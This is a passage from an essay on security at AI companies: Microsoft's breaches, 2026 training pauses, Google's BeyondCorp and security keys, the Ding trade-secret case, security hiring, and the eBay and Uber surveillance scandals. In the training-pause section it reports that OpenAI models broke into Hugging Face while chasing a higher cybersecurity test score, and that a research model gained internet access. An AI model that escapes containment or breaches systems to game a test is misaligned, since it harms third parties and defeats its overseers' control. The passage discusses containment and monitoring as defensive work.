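In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft had released a fix on July 8, but it was incomplete, and attackers got around it before Microsoft released emergency updates later that month. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to two groups working for the Chinese government. The victims reportedly included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

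Customers owned these servers and ran them in their own buildings, so the attacks don't contradict Microsoft's figures, which cover its own logins but not attacks like these. The Security Development Lifecycle was supposed to prevent failures such as an incomplete fix to an old product, but the teams that maintain old products are rarely the ones executives care about most.

That same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. American "escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to tell what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for this work. In September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft, arguing that insecure default settings had contributed to a ransomware attack on the hospital group Ascension. Microsoft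 replied that it discouraged use of the old encryption method involved, but that switching it off abruptly would break many customers' systems.

This does not show that the initiative failed. Microsoft is one of the biggest targets in the world, and nobody can observe the intrusions that the initiative prevented. Some of the criticism also concerns arrangements that predate it. But the arrangement with engineers in China lasted until reporters wrote about it, some twenty months after the initiative began. One would hope that a company whose leaders put security first would have found the arrangement itself.

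### What research finds about top management

Researchers have mostly studied leaders' influence by asking employees about it. In *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*, Hu, Dinev and colleagues (2012) surveyed employees about top managers' participation in security, the company's culture, and their own intention to follow security policy. Employees who saw top managers taking part had better attitudes to the rules, felt more strongly that others expected them to comply, and felt more able to comply. These attitudes and beliefs accounted for all of management's apparent effect on employees' intention to comply.

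That is plausible, but a survey like this can't show that managers caused the difference. Employees who already care about security may pay more attention when an executive mentions it. Good security in a team can also make its leaders more supportive, because supporting it takes less effort. The same people also answer both sets of questions in one sitting, so anyone inclined to give favorable answers will rate both their managers and themselves highly. If this tendency accounts for 20% of the variation in each score, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.2 even when management has no effect. Surveys also record what people intend to do, and an engineer who intends to follow the rules may still break them when working late at night.

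Research on workplace safety provides better evidence. Dov Zohar's *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) describes an experiment at an industrial maintenance center. Researchers regularly interviewed workers about their recent conversations with their supervisors and told each supervisor every week how often safety had come up. More senior managers got the same information and used it to make clear that safety was a high priority. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Groups whose supervisors got no feedback didn't change, which makes it much more likely that the supervisors caused the improvement.

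The result may not carry over fully to security, because an earplug is easier to see than a careless conversation and no foreign intelligence service is trying to trick workers into taking their earplugs out. But it suggests that leaders exert much of their influence through the managers below them. An executive's speech about security will do little to change how a researcher behaves if the researcher's own manager only asks when the experiment will be done.

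An AI company could run a similar test with fairly little effort. It could randomly choose half of its teams and, each week, briefly ask a few members of each team whether their manager had raised security or accepted a delay because of it. It would give the managers the results. After three months, it would compare the two halves on things it can observe, such as unused access and how quickly people report lost laptops. The other teams would then get the same feedback.

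### What AI companies gave up in 2026

Leaders of AI companies all say that security is a priority, so what they gave up is more informative. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training, which is about the most valuable thing they do. Their reasons differed, though people tend to call all of these delays "safety" pauses.

Security here means keeping thieves from stealing a model. Containment means keeping the model from escaping its test environment or getting into other people's computers. Alignment means making the model behave as its developers intend. A company can do well at one of these and badly at another.

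| Step | What the company gave up | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks of some training, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Containment, monitoring and alignment |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Containment |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved | Preventing misuse |
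| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining its next model | Security of weights, and alignment |

OpenAI's two-week summer pause came after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the pause to strengthen and attack its own research environments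 and to extend its monitoring. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Neither of OpenAI's pauses was mainly about theft, but some of the work probably helps prevent it, because files are harder to copy out of a research environment that a model can't escape. The work does not protect against a researcher who describes a training method to a friend, or against a recorder behind a television.

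Of the four delays, only Anthropic's has the security of model weights as a stated purpose. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it is replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 100 will work on security. Even if they all did, six weeks of their time would come to only about 12 person-years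 of work, so the move matters much more if they stay in their new roles after January.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, think the delay will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' difference, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, on smaller experiments and with the models they already have.

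The two views are compatible, since Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, while the forecasters are talking about when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic expects to make up some of the delay, but far from all of it. The low estimate makes the delay less impressive as a sacrifice, but it is encouraging for security because it suggests that a company can stop for six weeks to protect its weights without losing much research progress. Leaders who say they can't wait for a security fix should have to explain why their case is different.

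Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't independent confirmation. The wait mostly concerns the pace of AI progress, and would help security only if Anthropic used the two weeks to check who and what could access the new weights.

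Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend. If shareholders did like the delay, Amodei sacrificed less than he appeared to, but other chief executives are more likely to copy him. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he told new recruits to let the companies they had turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Within hours of his essay, OpenAI said it had taken a similar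 step with its next flagship model.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Commenting in September on that summer's slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

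Anthropic could answer some of these doubts by letting outsiders test its security. It has already given outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, access to its models similar to that of employees, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. He could write down now which security work has to be finished before training starts, and let outsiders with the right expertise check it by trying to steal a dummy set of weights. If they succeeded in January, his decision about extending the delay would show everyone at Anthropic whether security came first.

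## Making safe behavior the default: Google after the 2009 intrusion

A chief executive can delay a training run with one decision, but can't watch thousands of employees every time they type a password into a web page. After hackers broke in during 2009, Google mostly changed its systems so that a careless moment would do little harm, rather than relying on employees to be careful every time. Its engineers published detailed accounts of how they did it. Google's defenses against outsiders seem to have become very good, but one of its own engineers copied AI secrets for about a year.

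### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate systems and traced it to China. On January 12, its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced the attack in Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). He wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, without specifying what kind, and that they also seemed to want access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They accessed two accounts but saw only details such as subject lines. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in a campaign now known as Operation Aurora.

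Drummond didn't explain how the attackers got in. *Google's response to being attacked by China* (Esler, 2010) attributed the intrusion to phishing messages aimed at particular people. The evidence is better on what the group looked for once it was inside a company. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it wanted the source code of login systems, the names of the engineers who wrote them, and where companies kept the keys behind their login cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Someone with that knowledge can try to pose as any user. Google later linked the same group to Storm-0558, which broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

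Google was the only victim to confirm the attack and publicly blame China. Drummond announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its offices in China. After that, every Google employee knew that the company had been robbed and that its leaders took the theft seriously, which probably made the inconvenience of later security measures easier to explain.

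### Why Google stopped trusting its own office network

Most companies at the time relied on a firewall around the office network. Anyone inside could reach the internal tools, and people at home connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a laptop behave as if it were in the office. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, point out that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it. A single employee who opens a malicious attachment can let an attacker in.

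Google's replacement, BeyondCorp, applies the same checks to an engineer at headquarters as to one in a coffee shop. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which each company device carries a certificate, a digital identity card that is hard to forge. When an employee opens an internal tool, the request goes to an access proxy, a gateway in front of the tool. The proxy confirms who the person is and which device they are using. It also checks the device's trust tier, which other software has already assigned based on factors such as disk encryption and recent security updates. Each tool requires a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks a critical update may reach only the pages that help to fix it, and a stolen laptop is blocked from every tool.

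The device inventory is the difficult part. Google's drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. These sources often identify the same laptop differently, such as by an asset tag in one and a hard drive's serial number in another, and repairs move parts between machines. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatches in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their tools. A startup that enforces strict rules using an inaccurate inventory will quickly turn its staff against security.

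### Moving staff without breaking their work

Google built a new network with the strict rules already in place, rather than tightening the old one application by application, and moved devices onto it when they were ready. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team determined which devices were ready. It sampled traffic on the old network to find tools that would stop working on the new one. It also installed a simulator on employees' computers that checked each connection against the new rules and logged those the new network would block, without blocking them. Google automatically moved computers whose traffic complied with the rules. The rest stayed on the old network while engineers fixed or replaced the tools that caused the problem.

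Once most web-based tools were behind the proxy, Google used this process to move more than half of its devices within a year. Later, it moved everyone at a site by default, except people whose jobs depended on tools that weren't ready.

Google attached an owner and an expiry date to each exception, and software enforced both. This put pressure on the team that ran an outdated tool, since its users could do little about it. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google withdrew VPN access in a similar way. If an employee went 45 days without using the VPN for anything that required it, an email warned that access would end in 30 days. Logging in occasionally wasn't enough to keep access, so this rule is harder to game than a simple count of unused permissions.

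Google also used some persuasion. Senior managers backed the project publicly, and the team handed out laptop stickers and held office hours. Employees with an urgent deadline could use a web page to postpone their own move without arguing with anyone. But Osborn and colleagues found that too many announcements led people who disliked change to overestimate its effects and ask for exemptions they didn't need.

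According to Peck and colleagues, BeyondCorp's share of the problems reported to technical support fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. That is impressive for a change to how a whole company connects, although the figure excludes people who gave up or found a workaround without asking for help. Google also tried to make refusals less annoying. An employee who was denied access could open a page explaining why and how to fix it. The page gave less detail to devices that Google trusted less, because the explanation would also help an attacker.

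### How a hardware key defeats a fake login page

The trick that fooled Twitter's staff in 2020, passing a password on to the real site as the employee types it, also works on a one-time code from a phone, because the code is valid wherever someone types it. A hardware security key removes this weakness in four steps:

1. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key creates two linked secrets for that site's web address. The site gets one, which is useful only for checking signatures. The other, which makes the signatures, never leaves the key.
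2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser gives the key this number and the address of the page that is actually open. The employee presses a button on the key.
4. The key signs the number and the address, and the site checks the signature.

A security key keeps an attacker out even when an employee is fooled by a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly different address. The attacker can fetch a random number from the real site and pass it on, but the browser gives the key the fake address. The employee never registered the key at that address, so the key has nothing to sign with. Even if the attacker got a signature for the fake address, the real site would reject it.

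*Security Keys*, a 2016 paper by Lang, Czeskis and other Google engineers, analyzes two years of use that began inside the company. According to CyberScoop's report on the paper, logging in with a key took nearly two thirds less time than with a code sent by text message. The keys never failed when the user did everything right, whereas codes failed 3% of the time, or seven or eight times a year for someone who logs in with a code once each working day. Yubico, which sells the keys, reports in *Google defends against account takeovers and reduces IT costs* that support incidents fell by 92% and that the keys saved thousands of hours a year.

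Google's own staff may have saved less time. Before 2017 they used codes from a phone app (Krebs on Security, 2018), which is usually quicker than waiting for a text.

The best-known result came in July 2018, when Google said that none of its 85,000 employees' accounts had been compromised since it introduced the keys for everyone, according to HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams*. The claim covers at most about a year and a half, and only takeovers that Google knew about. BeyondCorp was spreading through the company in the same years, so the result can't be credited to the keys alone. The claim is still believable, because the steps above show why phishing for a login would fail.

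A security key protects only the login, so malware on a laptop can still use a session the employee has already opened. An attacker can also phone the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost a key, so a company needs a strict process for replacing keys. Giving each employee a spare, as Google did, makes such calls rarer and therefore more suspicious.

Security keys also can't stop forged logins like Storm-0558's. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it rebuilt its identity systems after Aurora to guard against this. Where possible, it gives each login credential a unique number and records it in a database, so a forged credential has no matching entry. It also replaces its signing keys automatically where it can, and it shortened the life of credentials that it can't look up. This is Google's own account, and Google competes with Microsoft for cloud customers. The board also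 notes that the database check can't cover outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. Still, these changes would make forgery much harder, and they didn't require employees to learn anything.

### The engineer who copied AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centers that train its AI models. In May 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began copying internal documents. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he pasted text from the documents into the notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. By April 2023, prosecutors said, he had taken 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google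 Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that over two thousand of those pages contained AI trade secrets. They covered the hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers, including chip designs.

While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become the Chinese company's chief technology officer, then founded his own startup and ran it as chief executive. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

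In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the trade secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

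The court found no adequate proof that this was a case of Chinese state spying, though people often cite it as one. In some ways this makes it more worrying for an AI company. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it still worked for about a year, and an intelligence service would have coached its agent to do better.

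### Why strong defenses missed an insider

Google eventually detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But Courthouse News doesn't describe Ding as close to being caught until December 2023, about 19 months after he started.

BeyondCorp checks whether the right person is using a healthy company device to open something they are allowed to open. Linwei Ding presumably passed all these checks, since he had his own login and a Google laptop, and a security key would have confirmed his identity. None of this technology was designed to assess what an employee does with a document after opening it.

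The amount he read might not have stood out either. Spread over a year of working days, 1,255 documents is about five a day, which is normal for a curious engineer at an open company. He also pasted the text into notes instead of downloading the original files, the step companies most often watch. A better signal was the steady flow of PDFs from his work laptop to a personal account. Another was that he negotiated for a senior job elsewhere, and then pitched his own company to investors, while still a full-time employee. Software is unlikely to detect that, but a colleague or manager might.

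A company can block uploads to personal accounts, or let staff read sensitive documents only in a window that doesn't allow copying. Someone determined could still photograph the screen, but at ten seconds a page, 14,000 pages would take about 39 hours. These controls therefore deter the theft of large document collections, though they do almost nothing to protect a training method that a researcher can remember.

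Alarms for unusual behavior are harder to get right than blocks. If an alarm wrongly flags 1% of a 3,000-person company each month, the security team has about 360 innocent cases to investigate each year, and perhaps three real ones if one person in a thousand is a harmful insider. Investigators who treat everyone flagged as a suspect will badly damage trust. It would be more sensible to set alarms only on the most valuable documents and start by politely asking the person what they were doing.

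Narrower access would have helped too. Prosecutors said the material Ding took included chip blueprints, and it seems doubtful that a software engineer needed all of them. BeyondCorp can enforce a narrow access list as easily as a broad one, but someone has to decide who needs which document, and people in an open culture resist those decisions.

### What a startup can copy in a quarter

Security keys come first. Buying two for each of 1,500 people would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $50 per key, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. Contractors need keys too, and the company has to switch off older login methods, or attackers will use those instead.

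The company can also buy much of what Google had to invent. Google sells a version of the access proxy, as Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* explains. In three months, the company could list its laptops with ordinary device-management software, put its main web tools behind a proxy or a single login, and run the new rules in recording mode for a few weeks before enforcing them. At the same time, it could copy Google's practice of letting exceptions and unused access expire. It should also keep an emergency way in for a handful of people, as Google does, in case the new system locks everyone out.

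The rest took Google much longer. Peck and colleagues say that the new network controls took years to deploy everywhere, and that Google needed several more years before it could use the device inventory to assign laptops to networks. A director and a program manager coordinated a team spread around the world, but the owners of individual tools also had to do some of the work. Programs that don't run in a browser caused the most trouble. A startup has fewer old programs, but its researchers connect to computing clusters from the command line and start jobs that run for weeks. AI agents add a problem that Google didn't face in 2017. An agent can't press the button on a security key, so it needs its own credentials that expire quickly and give access to very little.

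### Culture change or a substitute for it

Escobedo and colleagues write that BeyondCorp is "completely invisible" to most employees. If security culture is a shared understanding of what is normal, a system that people don't notice seems unlikely to change it much. New hires at Google kept requesting VPN access they didn't need because they assumed that secure remote work had to involve some hassle, so Google had to explain in orientation that it didn't.

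But some habits did change. Pressing a security key to log in became normal, and the teams that ran internal tools learned that exceptions would expire. The secure way of working was also often the quickest, so staff had less reason to look for workarounds. People will also be more willing to listen to a security team that has saved them time when it later asks for something inconvenient. Google's published figures count things like devices and support requests, so they don't show how far attitudes changed.

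People who never have to think about security may get worse at it. For phishing, that risk seems worth taking, because a security key protects people even when they are tired, which lectures often fail to do. Google's approach helps much less with insiders and careless conversation. A default can't make an engineer mention that a colleague seems to be running a company on the side, or make a manager take the remark seriously.

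## Hiring security staff, including intelligence and defense veterans

Google could redesign its logins because it already employed plenty of security engineers. A startup has to hire them, as well as people for work that software does badly. At OpenAI, some employees raised concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

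### Whom to hire first

Infrastructure security engineers are hired first because the rest of the security team depends on their work. They set up logins and laptops, decide which servers hold the model weights, and limit what each program can access. An investigator can't find out who opened a document if no system recorded it, and a warning about foreign spies is of little use to a company whose contractors share passwords.

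The next hires work in detection and response, watching those records for intruders and removing any they find. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* describes a job that covers the alarms and the logs they rely on. At a small company, the same people can also watch for insider threats. One Anthropic listing is for an engineer to lead the response to everything from outside attacks to threats from insiders.

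A company needs a dedicated insider-risk team once it is too big for people to know each other, perhaps at a few hundred staff. Investigating a colleague takes tact and some knowledge of employment law, and a clumsy interview can ruin an innocent person's reputation. Anthropic has asked candidates for three to five years' experience with investigative interviews. Engineers also have to build the investigators' tools, which is the job of OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*.

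A startup needs locks and visitor badges from its first office, but it can wait to hire a full-time physical security specialist until conversations there are worth eavesdropping on. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI now has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A company that designs its own hardware must also protect factories and shipments. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* would compare shipping and purchasing records with employees' activity to find leaks.

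Counterintelligence staff find out which foreign services want the company's secrets, whom they are approaching, and how to stop them. This role comes last because it relies on all the others. But a company that expects to need SL4 should pay an experienced adviser for a few days a month much earlier, because rooms are expensive to alter once built.

### Pay and the shortage

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs showing that, by mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia had hired 16. These figures measure hiring rather than current team size, and they depend on what Revelio counts as counterintelligence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the size of its whole security team.

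Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that the top security executives can make $1 million to $4 million a year, including stock. It also compares two OpenAI listings. One, from early 2024, offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. The other, *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026), offers $230,400 to $500,000 and, according to Huxiu, requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance.

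Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, says demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia hired only 71 people between them, while US intelligence agencies employ tens of thousands. The shortage is probably of people who can do all of the following: question an employee politely, write a complicated database query and tolerate a startup. A company that drops one of these requirements and pairs an interviewer with an engineer will have far more candidates to choose from.

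### A team for 1,500 people

Suppose a company of 1,500 people has two offices and hires 500 people a year. Each security employee works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks, or 1,840 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so it takes five people to staff one position around the clock.

| Function | Staff | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | 18 | Six areas, such as logins or training clusters, with three people each |
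| Detection and response | 13 | Two seats filled day and night, plus three engineers who build alarms |
| Insider risk | 4 | 180 alarms a year at 12 hours each, two long cases at 600 hours each, plus two engineers |
| Physical security | 4 | Two per office, with contract guards on top |
| Counterintelligence and vetting | 4 | Two specialists, plus two people who spend 2 hours on each new hire and 25 more on each of the 60 most sensitive |

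The total is 43 people, or 2.9% of staff. At an average of $350,000 each, they would cost about $15 million a year before stock. All the workloads are guesses, and a company should replace them with its own figures after a few months. If the company doubled in size, the security team wouldn't have to, because staffing two seats takes ten people whether the company has 1,500 employees or 3,000.

The easiest way to reduce staffing is to have an outside firm handle monitoring on nights and weekends, so the company would need seven fewer people. But the firm would see the company's logs, and outsiders' access has already caused trouble for Anthropic. As a compromise, the firm could monitor ordinary office systems while employees take turns on call for the systems that hold model weights. The company's own AI models could also sort the alarms, which might make one analyst on duty at a time enough.

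### Who has moved from government to AI companies

Press reports tend to treat every former official at an AI company as a security hire. Most of the famous ones do something else.

| Person | Earlier job | Role at the AI company | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Member of OpenAI's board, from 2024 | Board |
| Rob Joyce | NSA cybersecurity director | Outside security adviser to OpenAI, by 2024 | Advice |
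| Dane Stuckey | Security chief at Palantir, a defense contractor | Joined OpenAI as CISO in 2024 | Security |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, for nearly 24 years | OpenAI's global head of corporate security, from 2025 | Security |
| Sasha Baker | Senior Pentagon policy official | OpenAI's head of national security policy | Policy |
| David Cohen | CIA deputy director | Anthropic's national security advisory council, from 2025 | Advice |
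| Dave Luber | NSA cybersecurity director | Anthropic's national security advisory council, from 2025 | Advice |
| Tarun Chhabra | White House National Security Council | Anthropic's head of national security policy | Policy |

Only Stuckey and Mahairas took jobs protecting the company day to day. Nakasone, a retired general, helps oversee security as a member of the board and its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic set up its council partly to advise on how governments could use AI, which is closer to sales than to protecting model weights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says that the independent trust that elects most of its directors is meant to include national security expertise.

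The staff who do most of the security work are less well known. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Job titles can also mislead. The title of OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) suggests that the job is about people misusing OpenAI's models, although it sounds like counterintelligence.

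Google DeepMind has less need for famous recruits because it can use Google's security staff. In 2022, Google bought Mandiant, an investigations firm founded by the former Air Force officer Kevin Mandia. John Flynn, who led DeepMind's security in 2025, came from the technology industry and was Uber's CISO during its 2016 breach.

### What veterans know, and what they may have to unlearn

Veterans know what an approach from a foreign service looks like. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says it may begin over drinks, at a conference or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep things secret. A security engineer from a software company has probably never had to think about this. The Justice Department alleges that the OpenAI engineer accused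 of planting a recorder had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Whether or not that is true, someone who had worked on such cases would at least know what to ask about a contact like that.

Veterans also have years of experience working with secrets. They can explain how to limit a project's information to the people who need it without stopping their work, and which security rules their former colleagues ignored.

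Intelligence and defense veterans' contacts may be less valuable than companies hope. A former official can't legally pass on a classified warning from an old friend, but they know which office to call and how to describe a problem so that someone there acts on it. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives call the help one-sided.

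Government security methods can fail within government too. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. Lawfare points out that routine monitoring didn't catch him. The FBI identified him only after it got evidence from a Russian source, and an AI company can't expect to have a source like that.

Some habits from intelligence and defense work won't suit an AI startup. Employees of an intelligence agency accepted intrusive checks to get the job and can go to prison for revealing secrets. In California, most noncompete agreements are void, so a researcher who dislikes a company's rule can join a rival the next week. A security chief from an agency may therefore lose good researchers by issuing an order that worked well in the old job. Agencies can also take months to approve new software, while an AI company may change its code hundreds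 of times a day. Many researchers don't care about rank and will expect a new rule to come with a reason.

Anthropic's insider-risk listing required one or two years of private-sector experience, which is a sensible filter but excludes people straight out of government. A company could instead test for the problem in interviews by asking candidates what they would do if its best researcher refused to leave a phone outside a meeting room. Someone who would first find out why, and then change the room or the rule if the reason was good, will probably do fine. New recruits from government could also spend their first month with a research team before they write any policy.

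### The critics' case

When OpenAI appointed Nakasone, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust the company again. He had some grounds for suspicion. People share information with ChatGPT that they might not tell a doctor, and earlier that year Senator Ron Wyden had published a letter in which Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought records of Americans' internet use without warrants.

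A director reviews budgets and plans, however, and has no reason to read anyone's conversations. OpenAI could have an auditor check the access logs to prove that Nakasone hasn't read any. Few people also know as much as he does about what a top intelligence service can steal. A board without that knowledge has to take the CISO's word for whether the defenses are good enough.

Selling to the government creates a conflict of interest that is hard to resolve. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to the industry's pursuit of contracts with spy agencies and the Pentagon, which it compares to lifebuoys for companies whose market values may fall. A former official who gives excellent security advice may still go easy on an agency that is about to sign a large contract. The company can reduce this conflict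 by keeping anyone who sells to the government out of decisions about government requests for data, and by never tying a security employee's bonus to sales.

Hiring from government may also weaken the agencies that companies rely on. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the US government's own AI teams as typically small and overextended, and says most of the country's AI security talent already works elsewhere. When a company hires an FBI agent at twice the pay, the FBI has one fewer investigator to warn everyone else. No single company can fix that, but each has good reason to share what its investigators learn with smaller companies that can't afford any.

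### Two security units that went wrong

Corporate security units can harm people outside the company as well. Uber's Strategic Services Group, which included former intelligence officers and was part of the department Joseph Sullivan ran, gathered information about rivals and threats. In 2017, a lawyer for Richard Jacobs, a former Uber intelligence manager, sent the company a 37-page letter alleging that its security staff had stolen trade secrets and spied on competitors. The letter emerged just before Uber was due to go to trial against Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, and the judge postponed the trial.

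Jacobs disowned some of the letter's claims when he testified. In 2021, he retracted accusations against members of the group who had sued him and said he regretted the distress he had caused. So it would be wrong to repeat the letter as fact. It is better established that staff used self-deleting messages and devices untraceable to Uber. In November 2017, Uber's new general counsel told staff to stop any competitive intelligence work that involved watching individuals.

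The eBay case is much worse, and nobody has retracted the allegations. Ina and David Steiner, a couple in Massachusetts, published a newsletter that sometimes criticized eBay. In August 2019, members of eBay's security team sent them live cockroaches, a bloody pig mask and a funeral wreath, posted their address online and followed them around their town. When police investigated, the team lied to them and to eBay's lawyers, and destroyed evidence. Seven people pleaded guilty, including a former police captain. James Baugh, the senior director in charge, got 57 months in prison. In 2024, eBay agreed to pay a $3 million criminal penalty and accept an outside monitor for three years.

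Shortly before the harassment, eBay's chief executive texted another executive about when to "take her down", meaning Ina Steiner. Prosecutors never charged him, and he says he knew nothing about the harassment. Baugh's team heard what executives wanted, had money and equipment, and treated a newsletter as a threat to the company.

Neither Uber's nor eBay's security unit had a firm limit on whom it could watch. No lawyer outside security had to approve an operation before it began, and no one independent reviewed the files afterwards. At Uber, self-deleting messages could leave no files to review. At eBay, junior analysts took orders from the man running the harassment and had no safe way to report him.

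An AI company can supply these controls fairly cheaply:

- The unit's written remit covers threats to the company's people, systems and secrets, and excludes critics, journalists and rivals' private lives.
- The general counsel approves, in writing and in advance, any surveillance of a named person.
- Investigators keep all their messages, including those with contractors.
- Someone who reports to the board reads a random sample of cases every quarter.
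- Analysts can refuse an order and report it to that same person.

These controls matter for employees too. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. A company is entitled to look for leakers, but the same tools could easily identify someone who has complained to a regulator about safety. California law now protects some of those complaints, so a lawyer should check the purpose of an investigation before anyone searches an employee's messages. Staff will also stop reporting other problems to the insider-risk team if they suspect it of hunting critics.

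### Why ordinary background checks fall short

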